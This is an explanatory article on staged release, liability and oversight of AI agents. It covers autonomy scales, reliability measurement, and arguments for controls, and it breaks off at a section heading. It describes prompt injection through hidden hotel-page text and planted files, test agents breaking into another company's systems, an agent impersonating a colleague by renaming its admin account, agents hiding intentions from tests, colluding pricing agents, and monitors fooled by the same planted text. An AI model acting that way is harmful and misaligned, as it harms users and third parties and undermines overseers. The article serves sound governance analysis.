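# Staged Release, Liability and Oversight of AI Agents

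## AI agents and three ways to govern them

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 began as generative models, which return text, an image or code when a person types a request and leave that person to decide what to do with it. An agent can send the email, run the code or pay the bill itself. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and file expense claims, and regulators are working out what controls they need. Much of the debate concerns releasing models in stages, supervising agents while they work, and making someone pay for the harm agents cause.

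### How a generative model becomes an agent

Most of the difference lies in ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model the user's goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment service. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. It cannot click or pay by itself, so the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next call. The model then chooses another action, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or spending.

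*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoGPT, an early scaffolding program that took a high-level goal and had a language model repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and then an action. Agents that do longer jobs also need a memory, a store of earlier actions and their results that the model can consult.

Many assistants can search for live information, but an agent uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting to finish a task. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, draws this distinction in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). Agents can also direct other agents. In one of the forum's examples, a supervising agent waits until other agents have booked the accommodation before it assigns the flight bookings. Chan and colleagues warn that stopping an agent may not stop the others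 it has started.

### One booking, step by step

In a 2026 commentary on a US Senate bill about shopping agents, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine uses a simple example to show where problems arise. A user tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York". A generative model would list hotels and leave the rest to the user, but the agent continues to the payment page.

The agent must first turn the sentence into a search. The sentence gives no dates, price or district, and "good" might mean central, quiet, well reviewed or five-star. An agent with access to the user's calendar and past trips may guess well. It may also infer from one stay at a luxury hotel, on an employer's account, that the user always wants luxury. Even then, no component has failed, because the agent was filling a gap left by the instruction.

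Next the agent opens hotel and comparison pages, and the model receives their contents as text alongside the user's request. Language models sometimes fail to distinguish the user's instructions from other people's text. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions where a model will read them, which is called prompt injection. For example, a hotel's page could include a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI agents to book the penthouse. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects milder versions, in which sellers tune their pages so that agents favour them, and doubts that the line between advertising and interference will be easy to draw. Criminals could plant text that makes the agent buy something the user never wanted or disclose the user's personal data.

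Suppose the agent then books and pays for a nonrefundable room at $900 a night when the user had $250 in mind. The cause could be a vague instruction, a planted one, or an error such as misreading a nightly price as the total. DRCF points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost instantly, which leaves the user little chance to follow what it is doing. Someone reading a list of hotels would have seen the price before paying.

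It is unclear who bears the loss when an agent makes the wrong booking. The Senate bill would require platforms to admit users' agents, but Davis Wright Tremaine observes that it does not divide such losses among the consumer, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider. Existing rules on unauthorised payments fit poorly because the user authorised a booking, but not the one the agent made.

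### Who can prevent what

The developer, the deployer and the user could each have stopped the $900 booking. The developer, which trained the model, could have trained it to disregard instructions in web pages and tested whether the training worked. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent into use, often with another company's model, as Microsoft does when it builds OpenAI's models into its products. In the hotel case, this might be a travel company. The deployer chooses the agent's tools, whether to cap its spending, whether a person must confirm payments, and what to log. The user could have stated a budget or withheld the card number.

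Third parties, who have no contract with the developer, the deployer or the user, can take almost no precautions. If an agent enters a travelling companion's passport details on a fraudulent site, the companion may not even know that an agent made the booking. Agents can also harm an organisation that has no part in the task, as happened in July 2026 when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

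These roles overlap. A person who connects a language model to AutoGPT at home is both user and deployer, and has also built part of the agent. Chan and colleagues add the providers of tools, such as the hotel's website, and of the computers that run the model. The deployer can generally see everything the agent outputs, while the hotel's website receives only the requests sent to it. A rule that binds only one party therefore doesn't cover precautions that only another can take. For example, a developer may test a model thoroughly without learning anything about the spending cap that a travel company later removes.

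### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed several scales for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the role left to the user. The paper's running example is a research task on the economic effects of generative AI, while the table here applies the same levels to the hotel.

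| Level | User's role | The hotel booking | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip; the agent suggests searches and summarises reviews | Direct every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent draw up a plan and split the work | Edit the plan, or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the search and asks about budget and district | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
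| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a room and asks only for a missing password or a yes to the payment | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays | Read the log, or use an emergency off-switch |

Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort a company's agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles and to the levels for self-driving cars. The same label can mean different things on different scales. The "operator" is a person at the lowest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, but a mid-level system that completes a bounded job from start to finish in DRCF's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, includes one on which the "consultant" is the AI.

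Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised. If the claim is right, a government or company can tighten limits on what an agent can access and leave unchanged how much it may do without asking, or the reverse. Staged autonomy, in which an agent is given more autonomy as its record justifies it, depends on being able to set the level deliberately.

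The levels don't cleanly separate an agent's design from its capability. To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it first with no human help, rating it at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate, and otherwise adding help round by round until it does. That procedure measures capability at least as much as design. The difference between the upper levels also shrinks when users stop paying attention. If a user approves every request without reading it, an agent nominally at level 4 operates close to level 5. Feng and colleagues raise this problem of rubber-stamping, along with the harder problem that an agent told to ask before taking "consequential" actions must recognise which actions those are.

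As of March 2026, DRCF placed most working agents in the lower and middle parts of its scale. The more autonomous ones commonly had human approval steps and spending limits. DRCF described the top two levels as still largely theoretical.

### What agents can do in late 2026

That description is already becoming outdated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure and put the best models at around 50 minutes. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported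 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. According to METR, agents do worse on messier work. Failures also cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third, so for many tasks a second attempt would not have helped.

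Governance decisions need a figure for high reliability, but METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% success because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. A travel company deciding whether to let an agent pay without confirmation would want that figure for hotel bookings rather than software. Results from office work give some reason for caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

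### Before, during and after

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a model in steps before it is widely used. Each step adds people or removes restrictions, and the developer checks the results before the next one. The aim is to find dangerous behaviour while few people have the model and the developer can still hold it back.

Oversight takes place while an agent is in use, through approval steps, monitoring, logs and a way to shut it down. It is meant to catch wrong actions before they take effect, or soon enough to limit the damage.

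Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court or a statute determines who pays. It is meant to compensate the injured and to encourage those who can prevent harm to do so. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand, but how much care it takes may depend on whether it owes damages only when it was careless (negligence) or regardless of its precautions (strict liability).

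Staged release, oversight and liability each have gaps that the others can help fill. Chan and colleagues explain that testing before deployment cannot be enough, because deployers and users later retrain models, connect them to new tools and add new scaffolding, and because two copies of one model can behave differently under different instructions. Oversight can detect those additions, but a human supervisor struggles to keep up when an agent compares offers, accepts one and pays within seconds. Liability does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular error, but someone must find out afterwards what the agent did and on whose behalf, which is hard without the logs that oversight produces.

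The harder a harm is to undo, the stronger the case for controls that act before it happens. If an agent books an overpriced hotel room, a refund can make up for the mistake, so a rule about refunds might be most of what is needed. But if the agent gives a passport number to a thief, a refund does not undo the harm.

### Why the evidence has to come from several places

Evidence on these policies comes from experiments, records of use and investigations of failures, and the hotel case shows that each can settle little on its own. Researchers can plant an instruction on a test page and count how many agents obey it, but this doesn't measure how often real hotel pages carry such instructions. Records of use come from real bookings, but they cover only what companies chose to log. They also describe agents that already worked under some restrictions, so a low rate of harm might mean that the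 agents are safe or that the restrictions worked. Investigators can reconstruct a single failure in detail without learning how many similar tasks went well.

The history of past releases doesn't show what different rules would have changed, because nobody can rerun a launch under them. Economists can compare rules that no country has tried, but they have to assume how companies and users would respond. Statutes and court decisions establish what a company must do or who must pay, but not whether anyone behaves more carefully because of them. Driving, medicine and nuclear power offer decades of experience with dangerous technology, though the lessons may not transfer to AI agents, whose users can give them new tools every week. Researchers can identify a risk from how agents work before any data exist, but they can't determine its size that way.

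Findings also go out of date quickly. At the rate of improvement Kinniment and colleagues report, a 2025 experiment may understate what agents can do by the time a regulator reads it. Even perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement. A regulator who knew exactly how many bookings go wrong with and without a confirmation step would still have to decide how much delay to impose on everyone to spare a few people a large loss.

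## Arguments for stricter controls on agents than on generative models

A confirmation step takes up some of every user's time, and few people would want one before a chatbot answers a question. Anyone who wants stricter rules for agents has to show that a model creates some danger when it acts that it doesn't create when it only writes text. Researchers have offered five main arguments for this, ranging from support for extra precautions to support for a ban on building certain agents.

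Much of the vocabulary comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who wrote when tool-using agents were still rare. They draw no line between agents and other software. Instead they list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
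- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another, or look a long way ahead.

The hotel-booking agent has a good deal of the first two and little of the last.

### No person between output and effect

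The simplest argument is that a generative model does harm only when someone acts on its output, and that person may notice a mistake or refuse. An agent acts without any such person, so some other check should take that person's place. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) gives hacking as an example: malicious code from a chatbot does its damage when a user deploys it, whereas an agent can break into a website by itself.

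The first premise is too strong, since a defamatory or manipulative text can injure someone as soon as a person reads it. People are also an inconsistent safeguard. A programmer who pastes in code without reading it adds delay but no judgement. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 1980 in which human checking was crucial. Computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered that the alarm was false only by comparing separate warning systems. They had independent evidence, which a user who sees only an agent's own summary and a "confirm" button lacks.

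When an agent can affect outsiders and a competent person would have caught its errors, removing that person removes a safeguard that something else has to supply. The absence of a person is not enough on its own to make a machine dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product.

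### Speed, copies and actions that cannot be undone

A company can run many copies of an agent at once, each acting faster than a person can follow. If some of those actions are irreversible, a fault can do wide damage before anyone intervenes, so the controls must be in place before the agents start. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI system that only imitated human thinking could still gain superhuman abilities by running many copies in parallel with fast communication between them.

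An agent works out its actions as it goes, and every copy shares the weaknesses of one model. Ordinary software is also fast and easy to copy, and a payroll program can pay thousands of people in a minute, but its programmers wrote down in advance what it would do. Problems can also spread between agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which hostile content in shared files reached 60–80% of the agents over up to eight handoffs.

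Engineers usually deal with a crash by restoring a saved state and trying again. With agents, both steps can cause harm. Restoring an agent's memory does not recall an email it has sent, and an agent that never receives confirmation of a payment may pay twice. Conventional software attaches an identifying key to a request so that the receiving system can discard repeats. But a model may word its second request differently, and a key derived from the wording will not match. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another test, putting a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, which suggests that good engineering can remove much of this problem.

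Some harms from mass use develop slowly, through actions that don't look alarming individually. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A reviewer who approved each rent separately would probably have seen nothing wrong. The algorithm was not the kind of agent that books hotels, so the case supports monitoring the total effect of any widely used system, agent or not.

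### Errors that compound

Suppose an agent must complete N independent steps and gets each one right with probability p. The chance that it gets them all right is p^N. At 99% per step, that chance drops below half at step 69 and is about 37% over 100 steps. To complete 100 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent would need to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step. An agent that looks reliable at every step may therefore be unreliable over a whole task, so controls should tighten as unsupervised runs get longer.

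*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that small improvements also compound. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the number of steps an agent can complete without error half the time doubles, from about 69 to 138.

Independence between errors is a strong assumption, and dropping it can greatly raise or lower the estimated success rate. With a 1% error rate at every step of a 100-step task, 99% of runs are free of errors if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because those runs involve a website the agent can't read. But if every run contains exactly one error, with the errors spread evenly across the steps, no run is error-free. A 99% success rate per step is therefore compatible with a success rate for the whole task anywhere from zero to 99%.

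The calculation also assumes that one error ruins the task. Wang and colleagues replace this assumption with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails permanently with probability b. Their example sets q at 3% and b at 5%, and the table also shows the calculation for q at 1%.

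| New errors per step (q) | Chance of correcting an error at each step (r) | Runs that are clean at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 5% |
| 3% | 25% | 58% |
| 1% | 0 | 37% |
| 1% | 25% | 83% |

On these assumptions, an agent that makes three times as many errors but can correct them does better than one that never corrects any. A buyer or regulator who looks only at accuracy per step would choose the one that does worse.

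The evidence on whether agents correct themselves is mixed. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models make more mistakes when their input includes their earlier mistakes. The effect persists in larger models, although letting a model reason before it answers reduces it. However, Wang and colleagues cite a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small pieces, with error checks and votes on each.

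In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's early time-horizon results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, and the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

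Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale. Ord's constant failure rate is the case k = 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for leading models lay between 0.6 and 0.9, which means that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. For a given 50% horizon, a declining failure rate shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability. At k = 0.7, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would complete 32-hour tasks 32% of the time instead of 25%, but its 99% horizon would shrink from 14 minutes to a little over two.

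Even that curve doesn't establish how the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same declining pattern. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the long and short versions. A tester therefore can't predict reliability on longer tasks by raising the reliability measured on short ones to a power.

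The compounding argument is about failures, many of which are harmless. For example, a booking agent that gets stuck may book nothing. The argument supports more checks on longer runs where an error could hurt someone, and it weakens as models become more accurate.

### Vague goals and unwanted means

A user gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the means. Some ways to achieve the goal are ones the user would have forbidden if they had thought of them. The more widely an agent searches, the more likely it is to find one of these, so someone has to limit the means as well as check the result.

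The same freedom makes agents useful. Chan and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that baffled observers. A program following detailed human instructions might never have played that move. Bengio and colleagues compare the danger to loopholes in laws. Nobody can list every form of wrong behaviour in advance, so someone with enough skill and motivation can satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They add that almost any goal could give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both would help it achieve that goal.

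Wang and colleagues report a minor case in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The renaming was an unwanted means, but it was also useless. Such blunders should become rarer as models improve, while the cases Bengio and colleagues fear, in which a forbidden method works, should become more common. Limits on access are the natural response to both problems, and withholding administrator rights would have prevented the renaming, but these limits only work against methods that someone thought to block.

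A system without tools can also pursue its goal by unwanted means. Recommendation systems act only by choosing what to show next, but Chan and colleagues cite research showing that those trained to maximise engagement over long periods have an incentive to change what their users want.

### Good behaviour that tests cannot confirm

The argument with the strictest conclusion comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in the journal *Science*. It concerns "long-term planning agents", and above all those that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

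1. An agent that pursues a reward which people can withhold has an incentive to escape their control if it gets the opportunity.
2. Until then, a sufficiently capable planner does better by behaving well.
3. A test that offers no real opportunity to escape will not reveal what the agent would do with one. A test that does offer one risks the very loss of control it is looking for.
4. Therefore no test can show that such an agent is safe, and developers should not have permission to build it.

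CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) centres its summary on the dilemma in the third step. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Cohen was a research fellow.

The first step is the most open to dispute. A model trained with rewards doesn't necessarily pursue reward once it is finished, just as a person raised on praise doesn't necessarily live for praise. Bengio and colleagues offer a version of the argument that avoids this assumption. Without any deception, a model may learn a goal that happens to match the intended one throughout training and testing but diverges from it in use. Testers can look for this mismatch with a more familiar remedy, which is to try more varied situations. Extra tests help much less against an agent that recognises tests and adapts to them. Experiments are needed to establish how often current models behave differently when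 tested.

Even if the argument is sound and tests cannot show that a very capable planner is safe, they can still catch one that misbehaves under observation, and a regulator could block it on that ground.

The phrase "sufficiently capable" is also hard to apply. An agent that could hide its intentions in a test could presumably hide its skill as well, so a regulator could not rely on tests to identify the agents the ban covers. Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. This partly solves the problem, since a regulator can count computer chips without relying on how the model behaves. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, so a fixed limit would need frequent revision.

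### More care, a licence or a ban

The arguments from the absence of a human intermediary, speed, compounding errors and vague goals all support more care with agents. A deployer can require approval for large payments, limit the number of copies of an agent, require keys for transactions and withhold access that the task doesn't need. None of these arguments shows that agents should not exist, because each describes a risk that someone can reduce.

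These arguments can support a licence where the possible harm is large and falls on third parties, who have no say in how careful the deployer is. But licensing works only if an inspector can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Cohen and colleagues argue that no test can do this for very capable planners, so they propose banning those agents instead. If they are right, a licence would not show that such an agent is safe.

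Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and prefer semi-autonomous ones over which people keep some control. They reviewed descriptions of agents and judged how benefits and risks change as autonomy rises for 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found many risks that grow and no clear benefit from full autonomy. These ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements of harm. The definition is also a problem, because the top level in their table covers any system whose model creates and executes new code, which includes coding agents in everyday use in 2026. If the words "beyond predefined constraints" exempt a coding agent that works in a sealed-off environment, the proposal becomes a demand for reliable containment, which is much easier to defend.

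Bengio and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, arguing that developers should not run an experiment that could cause extreme harm when nobody knows how likely that harm is. They propose building a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals in the world. One component would generate theories to explain observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. Researchers could use the system to form hypotheses. Deployers could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set level.

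One difficulty with the proposal is that if a system can accurately predict which plan would succeed, someone could use a simple program to carry out that plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to stop goals from emerging inside the model, such as training it on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world, but these wouldn't stop an outsider from connecting the model's answers to tools. The guardrail is more practical because it is meant for the agents that companies will build anyway. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable before an action is blocked.

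### The case against a special rule for agents

The loop that turns a generative model into an agent is easy to add. Mitchell and colleagues' table represents it with two lines of code, and AutoGPT added such a loop to GPT-4 in 2023. If the law is strict about agents and lax about generative models, people can easily turn a lightly regulated model into a strictly regulated agent.

This is a strong objection to regulating models by what their developers call them. A developer can foresee that customers will add tools, so it makes sense to test a "chatbot" with tools before release. But even after someone adds the loop, banks, employers and hospitals still control access to bank accounts, administrator passwords and medical records, and a rule can apply at the point where they grant it. The objection is strongest for models with open weights, because the developer cannot later withdraw the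 model from people who misuse it.

A second objection is that generative models can be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. A generative model's output takes effect only when a person uses it, but that is no safeguard when the person is a criminal who asked for malicious code. Some outputs therefore call for strict controls even if the model cannot act. The case for extra controls on agents still holds, because an agent can also do work that a criminal lacks the time or skill to do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that attackers could hijack agents to carry out automated attacks at scale.

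Other critics think that where a system is used matters more than its autonomy. An agent that sorts holiday photographs without supervision could be less dangerous than a generative model that advises the operators of a power station. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that companies in critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. The main reply, from Chan and colleagues, is that rules sorted by use, like those in the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, do not cover the development of a general system that people will later use in many sectors.

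In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law needs adjustment rather than replacement, because today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. As with a car or a drug, the maker is usually best placed to prevent harm and can spread the cost through its prices, while users should answer for risks they knowingly took. He sees calls for a completely new regime as part of a pattern in which each new technology seems to need its own law. He also worries that heavy liability would discourage tools whose wider benefits come later.

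The comparison works well for the $900 hotel room. It works less well for harms that no company could pay for or that nobody could reverse, because liability deters only those who expect to be around to pay damages. In December 2025, Herbosch limited his claim to the systems of the time and allowed that rapid progress might require deeper reform, and progress has been rapid in the year since.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute the priority given to restrictions. Two of them earlier wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, comparing AI to electricity and the internet and rejecting the habit of treating it as a separate species. All three call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect very capable models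 to remain widely available. If so, some people will obtain dangerous agents even if a few developers are restricted, and society needs defences that work when such an agent appears. They call resilience the most neglected of those defences. Restrictions also have drawbacks, and as an example they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

They do not reject controls on models. They describe alignment, the effort to make models pursue intended goals, as one defence among many, and grant that slowing change can provide time. They disagree with Bengio and colleagues mostly about whether the worst outcomes are recoverable. Resilience works well against fraud, outages and bad bookings, because a society can repair the damage and learn from it, but it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control. Someone who thinks that outcome has even a modest probability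 has reason to want restrictions as well as resilience, while someone who thinks it remote will mainly see the delay that restrictions cause.

### What should trigger a stricter rule

Lawmakers who want stricter rules for some systems need a test for which ones. The arguments point to four candidates.

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: the agent acts without human approval | An agent that books and pays unsupervised | A generative model whose advice people always follow; an agent whose user approves everything unread |
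| Capability: the model passes a threshold of skill or of resources used to build it | A powerful planner, before anyone deploys it | A weak agent with access to a company's bank account |
| Permissions: the agent can spend money, change records or run code | A simple agent connected to a payment system | Harmful text; access that an agent obtains without authorisation; dangers that arise while a developer is still building the model |
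| Domain: someone uses the system in a hospital, a bank or a power grid | A generative model that recommends drug doses | A general-purpose agent that starts with a shopping list and ends up in a medical account |

Rules based on capability or domain would also cover harmless cases. A capability threshold would include a powerful model that a mathematician uses only to check proofs, and a domain rule would include a hospital's software for drafting car-park notices.

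For everyday harms, permissions are a more practical basis for controls than autonomy. A deployer can list permissions and an auditor can verify them, whereas autonomy depends partly on how closely a user pays attention. Permissions also match the likely size of the damage more closely, since an agent with a $250 spending limit cannot pay for a $900 room however badly it reasons. A test based on permissions should cover combinations, because an agent that can both read private files and send email could leak those files, even though each permission is fairly safe alone.

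Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent capable of getting around the limits that people set. Restricting an agent's permissions would not address this concern, which requires a rule based on capability that applies before the developer finishes building the model. A legislature could adopt both kinds of rule, using permissions to set deployers' duties and capability to limit what developers may build. But it could not rely on the agent's own test results to set the capability threshold.

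## Oversight measures and the rules that require them

Restricting permissions is one of several ways to supervise an agent while it works, and most lists of the others go back to two papers. In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They proposed that companies do seven things: check that an agent suits its task, restrict its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious defaults, make its activity easy for the user to follow, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to someone, and keep the ability to interrupt it. The following year Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, three measures that reveal who is using agents and for what. They did not recommend immediate adoption, because the measures can also intrude on privacy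 and concentrate power.

By July 2026 the list had grown to ten principles, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew from academic research, existing governance frameworks and the practice of leading developers. The main additions are resistance to attack and stability among groups of agents. The rest are similar to those in the 2023 paper.

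### Limited permissions

A travel company that follows the principle of least privilege gives its agent only the access that a booking needs. The agent can search hotel sites and see which dates are free, but it has no access to email. It pays with a virtual card that declines any charge above the user's budget. The card would block an over-budget $900 room regardless of why the agent chose it, but it would allow a $240 room that is within budget and in the wrong city.

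The limits also make the agent less useful. It can't book a much better room at $260 or email the confirmation to a colleague. Users who run into such limits will ask for more access, and a company may grant it without much thought. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes this drift in financial services. A firm starts an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relaxes its confirmation rules and raises its limits. Without anyone deciding that it should, the agent ends up with the authority of a high-risk system but only the controls of a pilot. Staged autonomy would require someone to examine the agent's record before each increase.

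The software that applies the limit also matters. A deployer can write "never spend more than $250" into the model's instructions, but then the model has to interpret the rule correctly every time, even while reading a hotel's web page that may contain its own instructions. Joshi and colleagues report that the industry has settled on a separate program that checks each action just before it takes effect, and they cite products from Microsoft and Cisco. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries likewise advise checking every action rather than only once when the agent starts. In Joshi and colleagues' prototype, a check took less than 10 milliseconds, so the effort lies in writing the rules and keeping them up to date. The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, one rule lets an agent install software but requires it to notify the head of security.

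### Human approval

An approval step would also stop the $900 booking if it shows the user the price and cancellation terms and the user reads them. It can catch mistakes that a spending cap can't, such as the cheap room in the wrong city. But waiting for approval causes delay, and someone else may take the room while the user is in a meeting. A user who has to confirm every click also gains little from using an agent.

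Deployers therefore have to choose which actions need approval, and DRCF advises them to set clear thresholds. Ordinary software can require approval for any payment that is over $300 or non-refundable, but it can't enforce a threshold such as "any important decision". In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed a tiered system in its risk-management standards for agents. In PPC Land's (2026) summary, software monitors routine actions, staff review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most critical.

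Experiments are needed to measure how often people approve requests without checking them, but approval can fail even when the user is attentive. If an agent booking a hotel mistakes the nightly price for the total, it will repeat the mistake in its summary, so the deployer should display the amount from the payment request itself.

### Activity logs

A log records what the agent read, what it did and under whose authority. After the $900 booking, it can show whether the user's sentence was vague, the hotel planted an instruction or the model misread the price. To do this, it must include the page text the model received, because a list of payments would look the same in all three cases.

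The deployer has to make this record while the agent works, because rerunning the booking later may not reproduce what the agent did. The model may act differently on the same request, and the company's rules may have changed. To account for rule changes, Joshi and colleagues' prototype records which version of the rules applied to each decision.

Logs are cheap to store but can expose a lot of private information. A full record of one booking could include the user's calendar, past trips and passport number. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley researchers accept that comprehensive logging can amount to continuous surveillance. They recommend recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the records, and limiting how long they are kept. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because nobody knows before a failure which details an investigator will need.

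### Automated monitoring

Unlike a log, which helps afterwards, a monitor is a second program that checks the agent's actions as it runs. It might flag a payment several times larger than the user's past bookings, or an attempt to send a passport number to an unfamiliar website, and hold the action until a person has reviewed it.

Monitors raise false alarms, which delay legitimate bookings, and they miss errors that look normal. If the monitor is a language model and reads the same hotel page as the agent, the same planted text may mislead both. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues see a related problem inside AI companies, where developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to verify that oversight.

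A monitor that watches one agent can also miss harm that arises from interactions between agents. DRCF warns that pricing agents can reach collusive outcomes without anyone telling them to.

### Agent identifiers

An identifier shows the hotel's website that its visitor is an agent, which agent it is and perhaps whom it represents. Chan and colleagues present identifiers as a broader version of watermarks, the hidden marks some developers put in AI-generated images, because identifiers can accompany an agent's actions as well as its text and pictures. The hotel could use an identifier to refuse an agent whose user has withdrawn permission. A travelling companion whose passport details were mishandled could use it to start tracing what happened.

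Identifiers also have drawbacks for users. A hotel that knows it is dealing with an agent could quote it a different price, and an identifier that names the person behind the agent ends anonymous browsing. Criminals will leave identifiers off or forge them, and the Berkeley researchers note that an adversary can easily strip a watermark. A genuine identifier shows who is answerable for an agent but doesn't show that the agent behaves well.

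Agent identifiers have been adopted more slowly than permissions, partly because an identifier is of little use until websites recognise it. Joshi and colleagues cite work that extends common website login protocols so that an agent can present its own credentials and prove on whose behalf it acts.

### Incident reports and shutdown

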